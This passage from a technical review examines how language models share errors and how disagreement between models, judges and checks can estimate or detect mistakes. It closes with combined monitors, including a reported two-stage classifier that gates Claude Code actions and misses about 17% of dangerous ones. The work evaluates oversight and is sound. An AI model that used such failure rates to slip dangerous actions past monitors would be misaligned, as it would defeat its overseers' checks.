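c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1)),

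where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1. For example, if two models are always certain of their answers and right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42.

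An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA treats them as disagreement, as does a check that compares the models' answers. Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found that popular models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues had found the same trend with a simpler measure, but neither study shows what causes it.

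### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Suppose a judge model marks answers as correct when they match its own. The judge is wrong on 20% of questions, and the model it grades is wrong on 40%. Both are wrong on 16%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, or 9.6% of all questions. Both are right on 56%, so the judge puts the other model's accuracy at 65.6% when it is 60%.

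The same judge underrates a stronger model because it marks the model's correct answers wrong whenever its own answers are wrong. If the stronger model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the judge and the model are both wrong on 8%, the judge puts the model's accuracy at 82.8% instead of 90%. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges also greatly overrated models from their own company.

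Goel and colleagues studied judges that decide whether a written answer is right. Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test that usually offers ten options. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally lower for the larger judges. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

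### Attractive wrong options

Random choice is a weak baseline for matching wrong answers. Suppose a question asks for Australia's capital and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Most people who don't know will choose Sydney, including people who have never met or read the same books. If 75% of wrong answers are Sydney and the other two options get 12.5% each, two independent reasoners who are both wrong will match with probability

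0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59%.

That is almost exactly the average on HELM, so a 60% match rate doesn't by itself show that models learned the same errors from similar data.

Part of the attraction may come from the options themselves. In an earlier experiment, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o lists of possible answers without the questions, and it still strongly preferred some answers to others. He also compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than they would have by choosing at random. All 37 models got 160 questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven had either a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Near-unanimous mistakes may therefore be faults in the test. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they are far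 too few to explain the matching on the other questions.

A better baseline uses other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two wrong answers from the remaining models match on the same question. A pair that matches more often than this has something in common that the other models lack. This baseline can help an operator avoid unusually similar pairs, but because it also subtracts any mistake that all the models tend to make, it understates how many errors a comparison would miss.

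Models may also match because they tend to pick the same answer letters, but this does not explain the excess matches that Ding found between Claude models and gpt-4.1, because the expected match rate already accounted for this tendency. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that 24 models tended to pick certain letters, but this result depended largely on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

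Hard questions could also make models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested this with models that judged which of two responses was better. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Adjusting for how difficult each comparison was for a group of weaker, open-weight judges barely changed the 0.42 figure, so difficulty for those judges explains little of the correlation. Some comparisons may still be hard only for frontier models.

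The reason models share a mistake matters when choosing a verifier. If nearly every reasoner finds a wrong option attractive, a model from another company will probably choose it too. If the mistake comes from one company's training data or methods, another company's model may catch it.

### Choosing answers by agreement between models

Models whose errors overlap can still correct one another. The best evidence is *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem, then tested ways of choosing one. Self-consistency chose the most common answer. In the "jury" method, a panel of models from different companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the problem without seeing the twelve solutions. This method then chose the solution whose answer matched the most panel members' answers, with ties going to the answer more common among the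 twelve.

The table gives the accuracy of each method. The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve solutions was right.

| Question set | Self-consistency | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
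| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The jury did better on every set, although its lead on GPQA was not statistically significant. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is six problems out of 30. A panel with a stronger member, Claude Opus 4.8, produced similar gains. The jury also did better than Qwen3-235B did when scoring its own solutions, and it matched or beat four models trained specifically to grade solutions.

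Some of this advantage could come from adding stronger models rather than different ones. To separate the two effects, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated samples from a single model, averaging the single-model results over the same four models so that the members were equally accurate. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but the difference was just −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

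Liu also measured the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. It averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different companies. Most of the reduction came from using a second model, and using one from another company lowered the correlation only a little more.

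A panel of different models that chooses better answers may not be better at flagging wrong ones. On AIME 2024, agreement among one model's samples separated right majority answers from wrong ones better than agreement between models did, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. The two AUROCs describe different sets of majority answers, so the panel could have the lower AUROC and still make fewer mistakes.

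### The shared-error floor

No threshold on agreement can catch a mistake that every member of a panel makes. Liu calls the share of questions with such mistakes the shared-error floor, and derives a formula for it from four quantities:

- a is the models' average accuracy.
- ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors.
- s is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the "attractor", the wrong answer that other mistaken models also tend to give.
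- M is the number of models.

The formula assumes that each question has its own probability p that a model answers it correctly. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean a and a spread that produces the correlation ρ. For every model to give the attractor, all M must be wrong and all M must choose it, so

floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M].

The second factor is the product of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

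If three models each have an accuracy of 0.8, with an error correlation of 0.5 and an attractor rate of 0.5, then k is 1 and the three terms are 0.2/1, 1.2/2 and 2.2/3. The first model is wrong on 20% of questions, the second on 60% of those, and the third on 73% of the questions the first two both get wrong. All three are therefore wrong on 8.8% of questions. They all choose the attractor in one eighth of those cases, so the floor is 1.1%. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of questions and the floor would be 0.1%.

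The formula assumes that mistaken models are equally likely to choose the attractor on every question, which can underestimate the floor. Suppose that on half of the questions every mistaken model gives the same answer, and on the other half the wrong answers never match. The average attractor rate is still 0.5, but the floor is half of 8.8%, or 4.4%, and adding models lowers it more slowly. Liu refined the formula to allow for several attractors, but it still uses the same rates for every question in a set. On OlympiadBench, the original formula predicted a floor of 0.5% and the refined one 2.2%, while the measured floor was 4.0%. On the other sets, the refined formula was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured floor.

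The next table gives the measured floors for a panel of four models (the three jurors and Qwen3-235B). The last two columns are calculated from Liu's rounded figures for a check that flags the panel's most common answer unless all four models agree.

| Question set | All four agree | All four agree and are wrong | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 52% |
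| AIME 2025 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 0.4% | 91% | 12% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 1.4% | 48% | 5% |
| GPQA | 13% | 3.0% | 95% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 4.0% | 85% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 14.3% | 74% | 26% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 90% | 4.3% | 53% | 6% |

A low floor doesn't guarantee high recall. On GSM8K the floor is 1.4%, but the panel's majority answer is wrong on only 2.7% of questions, so the check misses about half of the errors. On GPQA the floor is low mainly because the four models rarely agree. When they do, they are wrong 23% of the time.

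Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition maths and non-trivial on science. The 4.0% floor on OlympiadBench doesn't fit that contrast. The zeros on AIME come from 60 problems in total, so by the 3/n rule the true floor could be as high as 5%.

The GPQA figure comes from six questions. In two of them, the models were right but worded the answer differently from the official one, which reduces the floor to 2%. In another, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the official answer was 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. There was a clearer shared mistake on a question about a particle accelerator, where all four made the same assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

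The answers in these examples are numbers or phrases, although Liu says the models chose an option letter. Written answers would match less often than choices among four options, so the floor could be higher on the usual multiple-choice version. The panel's majority vote was also right on only 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, while the 30 models in Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) averaged about 75% on a sample of the same test. Liu's floors may therefore partly reflect how Liu asked and graded the questions.

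### Colombian law and maths tutoring

Two studies from October 2026 found more agreement on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it may be the share of mistaken models that chose the most common wrong option. In that case, a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

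A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Manrique and colleagues say the vote didn't beat the best model because the models shared errors. The vote also counted the weaker models, with accuracies as low as 57.7%, equally with the stronger ones. Still, it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, so the models' errors differed enough for voting to correct many of them.

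Only five questions were answered incorrectly by every model, and some of these were poor tests of legal knowledge. One referred to a government resolution that the models had no access to, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

Models can also share a bias when the correct answer is a matter of judgment. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose pupils' difficulties from 100 excerpts of maths tutoring. Two researchers labeled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between any two models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the researchers' final labels. The models' majority label did no better than the best single model.

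The models too readily diagnosed a "conceptual gap", a misunderstanding of the mathematics. In one excerpt, the pupil got two divisions right before the recording became unclear. The researchers found too little information for a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The researchers found too little information in 21 of the 100 excerpts, while each model did so in only 9 or 10.

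The researchers' kappa was 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements, so each model agreed with the final labels about as well as the researchers had first agreed with each other. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable alternative readings. All three models received the same detailed instructions and 17 worked examples, which could have led them to choose the same labels. The study shows that models from three companies can agree with one another much more than they agree with people, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate.

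### Why the numbers differ

Much of the variation comes from what each study counted, because different measures can give very different figures for the same pair of models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are wrong on 12% of questions, which is 60% of each model's errors. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they share an error on 7.2% of questions, and comparing their answers misses 36% of the first model's errors. If their errors were independent, with the same 60% match rate, the comparison would miss only 12%.

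The same two models would give different answers to 21% of questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of MMLU-Pro questions and between 17% and 70% of GPQA questions, even when their overall accuracy was similar. Models can disagree this often and still share many errors.

The answer format also affects how often wrong answers match. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, or 5.7%. On the two leaderboards, wrong answers matched less often when most questions had ten options than when they had four. Numerical errors rarely match exactly, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models' rough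 estimates tended to be too high or too low on the same questions. A check that accepts any two estimates within a factor of two of each other could miss such errors.

The subject of the questions probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. A slip in a long calculation can lead to many different numbers, whereas a widely used convention or a common misreading of a legal rule leads to one particular answer. But models made unanimous errors on OlympiadBench and GSM8K, so shared mistakes occur in mathematics too. The question sets also differ in format and difficulty, and no study here varied the subject while holding these constant.

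Stronger models seem to share a larger proportion of their remaining errors. Besides the leaderboard results, Manrique and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on Colombian law gave similar answers, regardless of which company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6% between the consistent errors of two models, one five times the size of the other.

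Average correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixture of tests and on 6 of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, or about 3% in each case. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted far fewer such failures, even for panels with only one model from each company. This is probably because nearly every model fails on the same few questions, which an average over all questions hides. The 15 models may have given different wrong answers, so the share of questions on which they all made the same mistake could be lower than 3%.

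### Choosing models that fail differently

Choosing models that often disagree tends to select weak ones. Donghwan Kim tested five measures of diversity on 31,900 groups of two to four models. One measure, "strict diversity", is the share of questions on which at least one model in a pair is wrong. Among groups of three, its rank correlation with the models' average error rate was about 0.99, so it measured little besides inaccuracy.

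For example, suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and both are wrong on 5%. Their strict diversity is 15%. If two other models are each wrong on 40% and both are wrong on 35%, their strict diversity is 45%. The second pair appears three times as diverse, but when one of its models is wrong, the other is also wrong 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the first pair.

Majority votes beat the best member in only 10% of groups of three models. But in every group, at least one other model was right on some questions that the best member got wrong. Donghwan Kim found that, after controlling for accuracy, votes did somewhat worse when the models failed on the same questions more often. Other links between diversity and voting success changed with the method of analysis. It therefore makes sense to compare candidate verifiers first by accuracy and then by how often they fail together,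 which requires some questions with known answers.

Several choices lower error correlation, but most help only modestly or have drawbacks. Using another company's model instead of a second model from the same family reduced the correlation from 0.52 to 0.47 in Liu's tests. Mixing strong and weak models has a larger effect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate and would raise more false alarms. On the small models' numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, so choosing a model from a different family does not guarantee different errors. Even models with different weaknesses can fail together when they depend on the same source. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues found in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) that models that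 read the same false documents tend to give the same false answer.

It is unclear how far these measurements apply to the models available in late 2026. The leaderboard comparisons by Kim and colleagues and the CAPA results date from early 2025. Liu's newest panel included Claude Opus 4.8, but the published floors are for the older panel. Cohn and colleagues used more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, but tested them on only 100 excerpts, which had no clear-cut answers. None of these studies repeats the large comparison of wrong answers with the newest models, or tests whether mixing strong and weak models still lowers the correlation as much. A repeat would need harder questions, because a model that gets only 2% of a test wrong makes few errors to compare, and many of those may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

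## Estimating an error rate from disagreement

A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will die may want to know whether the model is less accurate than last year. This is a different task from finding the individual predictions that are wrong. An operator who knows that 10% of 10,000 predictions are wrong can decide to withdraw the model, but does not know which 1,000 to correct.

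Disagreement can give a good estimate of the error rate even if it is a poor check on individual answers, because false alarms can offset missed errors. In the earlier example where both models were wrong on 5% of questions, the 300 missed errors and 500 false alarms partly cancelled out, so the models disagreed on 12% of questions, close to the true error rate of 10%.

### From zero to twice the error rate

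In general, disagreement alone does not determine the error rate. Suppose two models are each wrong on a share ε of questions. With j and m as in the recall formula for two models (the share both get wrong, and the share of those on which their answers match),

disagreement = 2(ε − j) + j(1 − m) = 2ε − j(1 + m).

If ε is 10%, the models disagree on 20% of questions when they never fail together, and on none when they always make the same mistakes. An operator who sees 12% disagreement can conclude that the models' average error rate is at least 6%, since at least one of them is wrong each time they differ. She can't put an upper limit on it without further assumptions.

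### Copies of one network

The disagreement rate between separately trained copies of one network is often close to their error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of models, including neural networks and decision trees, trained on separate samples of data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the match also roughly holds when both copies learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. The table gives their averages for image classifiers trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

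| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Training both copies on the same data is more practical, because a developer does not have to split her labeled examples in two, but the disagreement rate is then usually lower than the true error rate. In the experiments, the test error of such copies was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

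### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the copies, taken together, are calibrated. Let s_k(x) be the share of all possible copies that assign input x to class k. The copies are calibrated if, for every class k and every share q,

P(true class is k | s_k(x) = q) = q.

For example, take all the photos that 80% of copies label "cat" and 20% label "dog". Calibration means that 80% of these photos show cats. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such a photo with probability

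0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

A random copy is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

If the share is q instead of 80%, both rates are 2q(1 − q), because the true label behaves like the answer of one more randomly chosen copy. The rates are equal for every q, so they are also equal over the whole dataset.

The disagreement and error rates need not match on any single photo. In the example, disagreement is 32% and error is 20% on each cat, while error is 80% on each dog. Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs of both kinds. This ruled out the simpler explanation that copies always get easy inputs right and guess at random on hard ones.

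If only 60% of the photos showed cats, the error rate would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, but disagreement would still be 32%. Shared errors also make the estimate too low, because a dog that every copy calls a cat adds to the error rate but not to disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues defined a calibration error that combines all the classes and proved that the average gap between disagreement and test error cannot exceed it, so calibration does not have to be perfect or hold for each class separately. The limit is loose, though. For copies that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

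### When calibration fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. To know that the copies are calibrated on new data, an operator needs labels for that data, and with those labels she could measure the error rate directly.

The operator also can't assume that calibration stays the same. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on other CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when the operator most needs to know the error rate.

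However, test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off. The objection therefore undermines the guarantee more than the original observation. Jiang and colleagues had also found that the equality held under some changes in the data. With pre-trained networks, it held approximately for most combinations of photos, art, cartoons and sketches. It failed when networks trained on photos classified cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches classified photos.

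### Predicting accuracy on changed data

A different method uses disagreement to estimate how much accuracy changes when the data change. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many kinds of change, models' accuracy on new data is a linear function of their accuracy on familiar data, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

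Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

Finding a and b directly would require labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows almost the same line as their accuracy does. An operator can therefore estimate a and b from the models' agreement without labels, then apply the line to a model's known accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

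CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new images that researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. On it, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses each model's own agreement with the others. On eight datasets where the linear pattern held, its estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. They describe the error as at most 2%, but it was higher on CIFAR-10.2, another collection of new images. Treating plain disagreement as the error rate was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same datasets, so the equality between disagreement and error for copies of a network gives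 poor estimates once the data change.

The method was less accurate on tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and on photos from wildlife cameras in new places, where it was off by about 5 points. In both cases, agreement between models did not follow a line either, so an operator could have seen without labels that the estimate was unreliable. This warning sign is the method's main advantage over other label-free estimates, but the evidence for it comes from particular datasets, not from a proof. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a counterexample in which researchers regrouped images by how blue they were, which they predicted from their theory would break the link between agreement and accuracy. The slopes also matched only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests.

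The alternative is to label a small random sample. If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from 200 labeled outputs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, similar to this method's errors. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful when labels are very expensive or arrive too late.

### An alarm for a deteriorating model

Deaths within 14 days of a prediction are an example of labels that arrive late. D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, is a method for warning that a model has become less accurate before such labels are available. It does not estimate the error rate, only whether to raise an alarm about a batch of inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

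1. Train the model with a last layer that outputs a bell curve for each logit instead of a single number. The model's normal prediction is the class with the highest average probability. Sampling from the curves produces alternative predictions.
2. Draw a batch of m held-out inputs from the familiar data. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch, calculate how often each set differs from the normal predictions, and record the highest rate. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
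3. Collect m new inputs after deployment and calculate the highest rate in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the recorded rates.

If ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th alternative prediction for input i and ȳᵢ is the normal one, the recorded rate is

φ = max over k of (number of inputs with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m.

Suppose α is 10% and 90% of the familiar batches have a φ below 24%. A new batch with a φ of 30% triggers an alarm. If the data have not changed, about 10% of batches will trigger a false alarm.

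The method looks for the highest disagreement because many models can fit the familiar data about equally well. If some of them give very different answers on the new data, the training data did not determine the right answers there. But the deployed model may still be right. Nguyen and colleagues try to prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in errors. Their proof requires a rise of at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. The rise in disagreement is one such difference, so it cannot exceed that distance and never meets the condition. Their guarantees therefore cover a rise in possible disagreement, not a loss of accuracy.

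The theory also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If a new treatment saved patients who would previously have died, the model's predictions could become wrong even though its inputs, and therefore its disagreement rate, hadn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if alternative models already disagree as much on familiar data as on new data, the alarm has little power however many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate original model makes this less likely.

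The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall, for different numbers of new inputs.

| Change in the data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

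These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and left out the others. An operator could do the same, since it requires only familiar inputs. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate, which requires examples of the deterioration that the alarm is supposed to find.

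The hospital test used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours. Nguyen and colleagues first trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year until the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change. (An appendix reverses which of the two changes was harmful, apparently by mistake.)

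The first result is more informative because an alarm that doesn't go off for harmless changes is harder to build. About 8% of the oldest patients died, compared with under 1% of the youngest, so the second change was very large. The alarm rates appear only in graphs, and neither test shows how D3M would handle a small but harmful change.

### Estimates for language models

The calibration result applies to any model that outputs probabilities, so it also covers repeated samples from one language model. If the model were calibrated in this sense, two samples would disagree as often as a single sample was wrong. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 was far from calibrated. On the GPQA results where at least 80% of samples agreed, two random samples could disagree at most 36% of the time, and they probably disagreed much less often, since many of these results had more than 80% agreement. The majority answer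 was wrong in 48% of those results, so at least 38% of the individual samples were wrong.

With three models, an operator can try to calculate each one's accuracy from how they vote. If each model answers yes or no, there are seven unknowns: the share of items whose right answer is yes, and each model's accuracy on the yes items and on the no items. The eight possible voting patterns provide seven independent frequencies. If the models' errors are independent within each kind of item, these frequencies narrow the unknowns to two possible solutions.

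*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a demonstration by the NTQR software project, tried this with older models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which judged whether 281 worked arithmetic solutions contained a mistake. The calculation estimated that 77.6% of the solutions were faulty, when 84.3% were, and put the Mistral model's accuracy on the correct solutions at 103.6%. An accuracy above 100% is impossible, so the operator can at least tell that something is wrong with the assumptions. Judging by the published counts, the graders' errors were only weakly correlated, by at most about 0.16 in either direction.

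The author also used the true answers to choose between the two solutions. An operator would normally choose the one in which most graders are better than chance, but two of the three graders recognised only about a tenth of the faulty solutions. A majority marked only 45 of the 281 as faulty, so a simple vote would have put the share at 16%.

Other recent studies compared how well language models agree with each other and with people. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three open-weight models all gave the same judgment about the emotion in a passage 85.2% of the time, so two of them chosen at random disagreed on between 10% and 15% of passages. The models' majority judgment differed from that of three people on 41.9% of passages, and on about a third of those where all three models agreed. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports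 a similar gap when models judged the coherence of replies to hate speech. In one comparison, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.717 with other large models but 0.214 with experts. The gap was much smaller when models scored one reply at a time instead of comparing two.

If the human labels are right, disagreement would greatly underestimate the error rate in these cases. But people were unanimous on only slightly more than 58% of the emotion passages, so many had no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed much more on texts that divided human readers. Disagreement on such texts partly measures ambiguity, so it can overestimate the error rate.

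Reference labels can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined judgments of whether summaries contained unsupported claims. When a GPT and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. Correcting the disputed labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points. A gap between disagreement and measured error can therefore come from mistakes in the labels as well as mistakes the models share.

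## Combining checks and acting on a flag

Every check misses some wrong outputs, but different kinds of check can miss different ones, so an operator may catch more by combining them. The operator must also set their thresholds and decide what happens to a flagged output.

### Any check, all checks or a learned score

The simplest combination flags an output if any check flags it. A stricter one requires every check to flag it. If two checks have recalls R₁ and R₂, and a share B of wrong outputs sets off both,

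recall with "any" = R₁ + R₂ − B,

recall with "all" = B.

Suppose two checks each have a recall of 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors, so together they catch 91%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they catch only 70%. The same formulas apply to false alarms. The table assumes that each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, that false alarms are independent and that 1% of outputs are wrong.

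| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Any, independent misses | 91% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Any, identical misses | 70% | 9.75% | 7% |
| All, independent misses | 49% | 0.25% | 66% |
| All, identical misses | 70% | 0.25% | 74% |

When the checks miss the same errors, flagging an output if any check flags it (the "any" rule) nearly doubles the false alarms and catches no additional errors. Flagging it only if all checks do (the "all" rule) removes most false alarms without reducing recall. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also concludes that the "any" rule helps when checks miss different errors, and the "all" rule helps when they raise different false alarms.

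Real checks usually fall between these extremes. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested two alarms on simulated robot arms. One looks for signs of failure in the current camera image, and the other looks for them in a prediction of what the robot's next movements will lead to. In 75 failed runs of one control model, the first alarm caught 45 failures and the second caught 58. Together they caught 62 (83%), compared with about 68 (91%) if their misses had been independent. Both alarms rely on the same learned description of images, which may explain some of the overlap in their misses. At least one alarm went off in 21 of 75 successful runs, and both did in 6.

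A learned score is more flexible. A small model takes the scores from all the checks and predicts whether the output is wrong, so it can give little weight to a check that repeats another. The ideal version ranks outputs by

p(scores | wrong) / p(scores | correct),

but estimating this ratio requires labeled examples from the data the checks will face. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. On 2,000 pictures of faces, a combination trained on other images had an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.996 for the best detector alone. After retraining on the same kind of faces, the combination did slightly better than that detector.

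Singh and colleagues also found that combining scores could produce serious errors when a detector failed to run. In an early version, a detector that could not open an image returned a score of 0, which meant "confidently real". They changed the system to treat such scores as missing, but it had not been trained to handle missing scores. When four of the five scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real photo, the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector with a shared preparation step, so they tended to go missing together. They recommend giving no verdict unless at least two different types of detector have returned a score.

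An operator can save computation by running a second check only on outputs that the first one flags. This is an "all" rule, because both checks must flag an output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using this design to decide whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action such as deleting files. A model first makes a quick yes-or-no classification, and if it flags the action, the same model reasons about it at length. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

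### Thresholds with a guarantee

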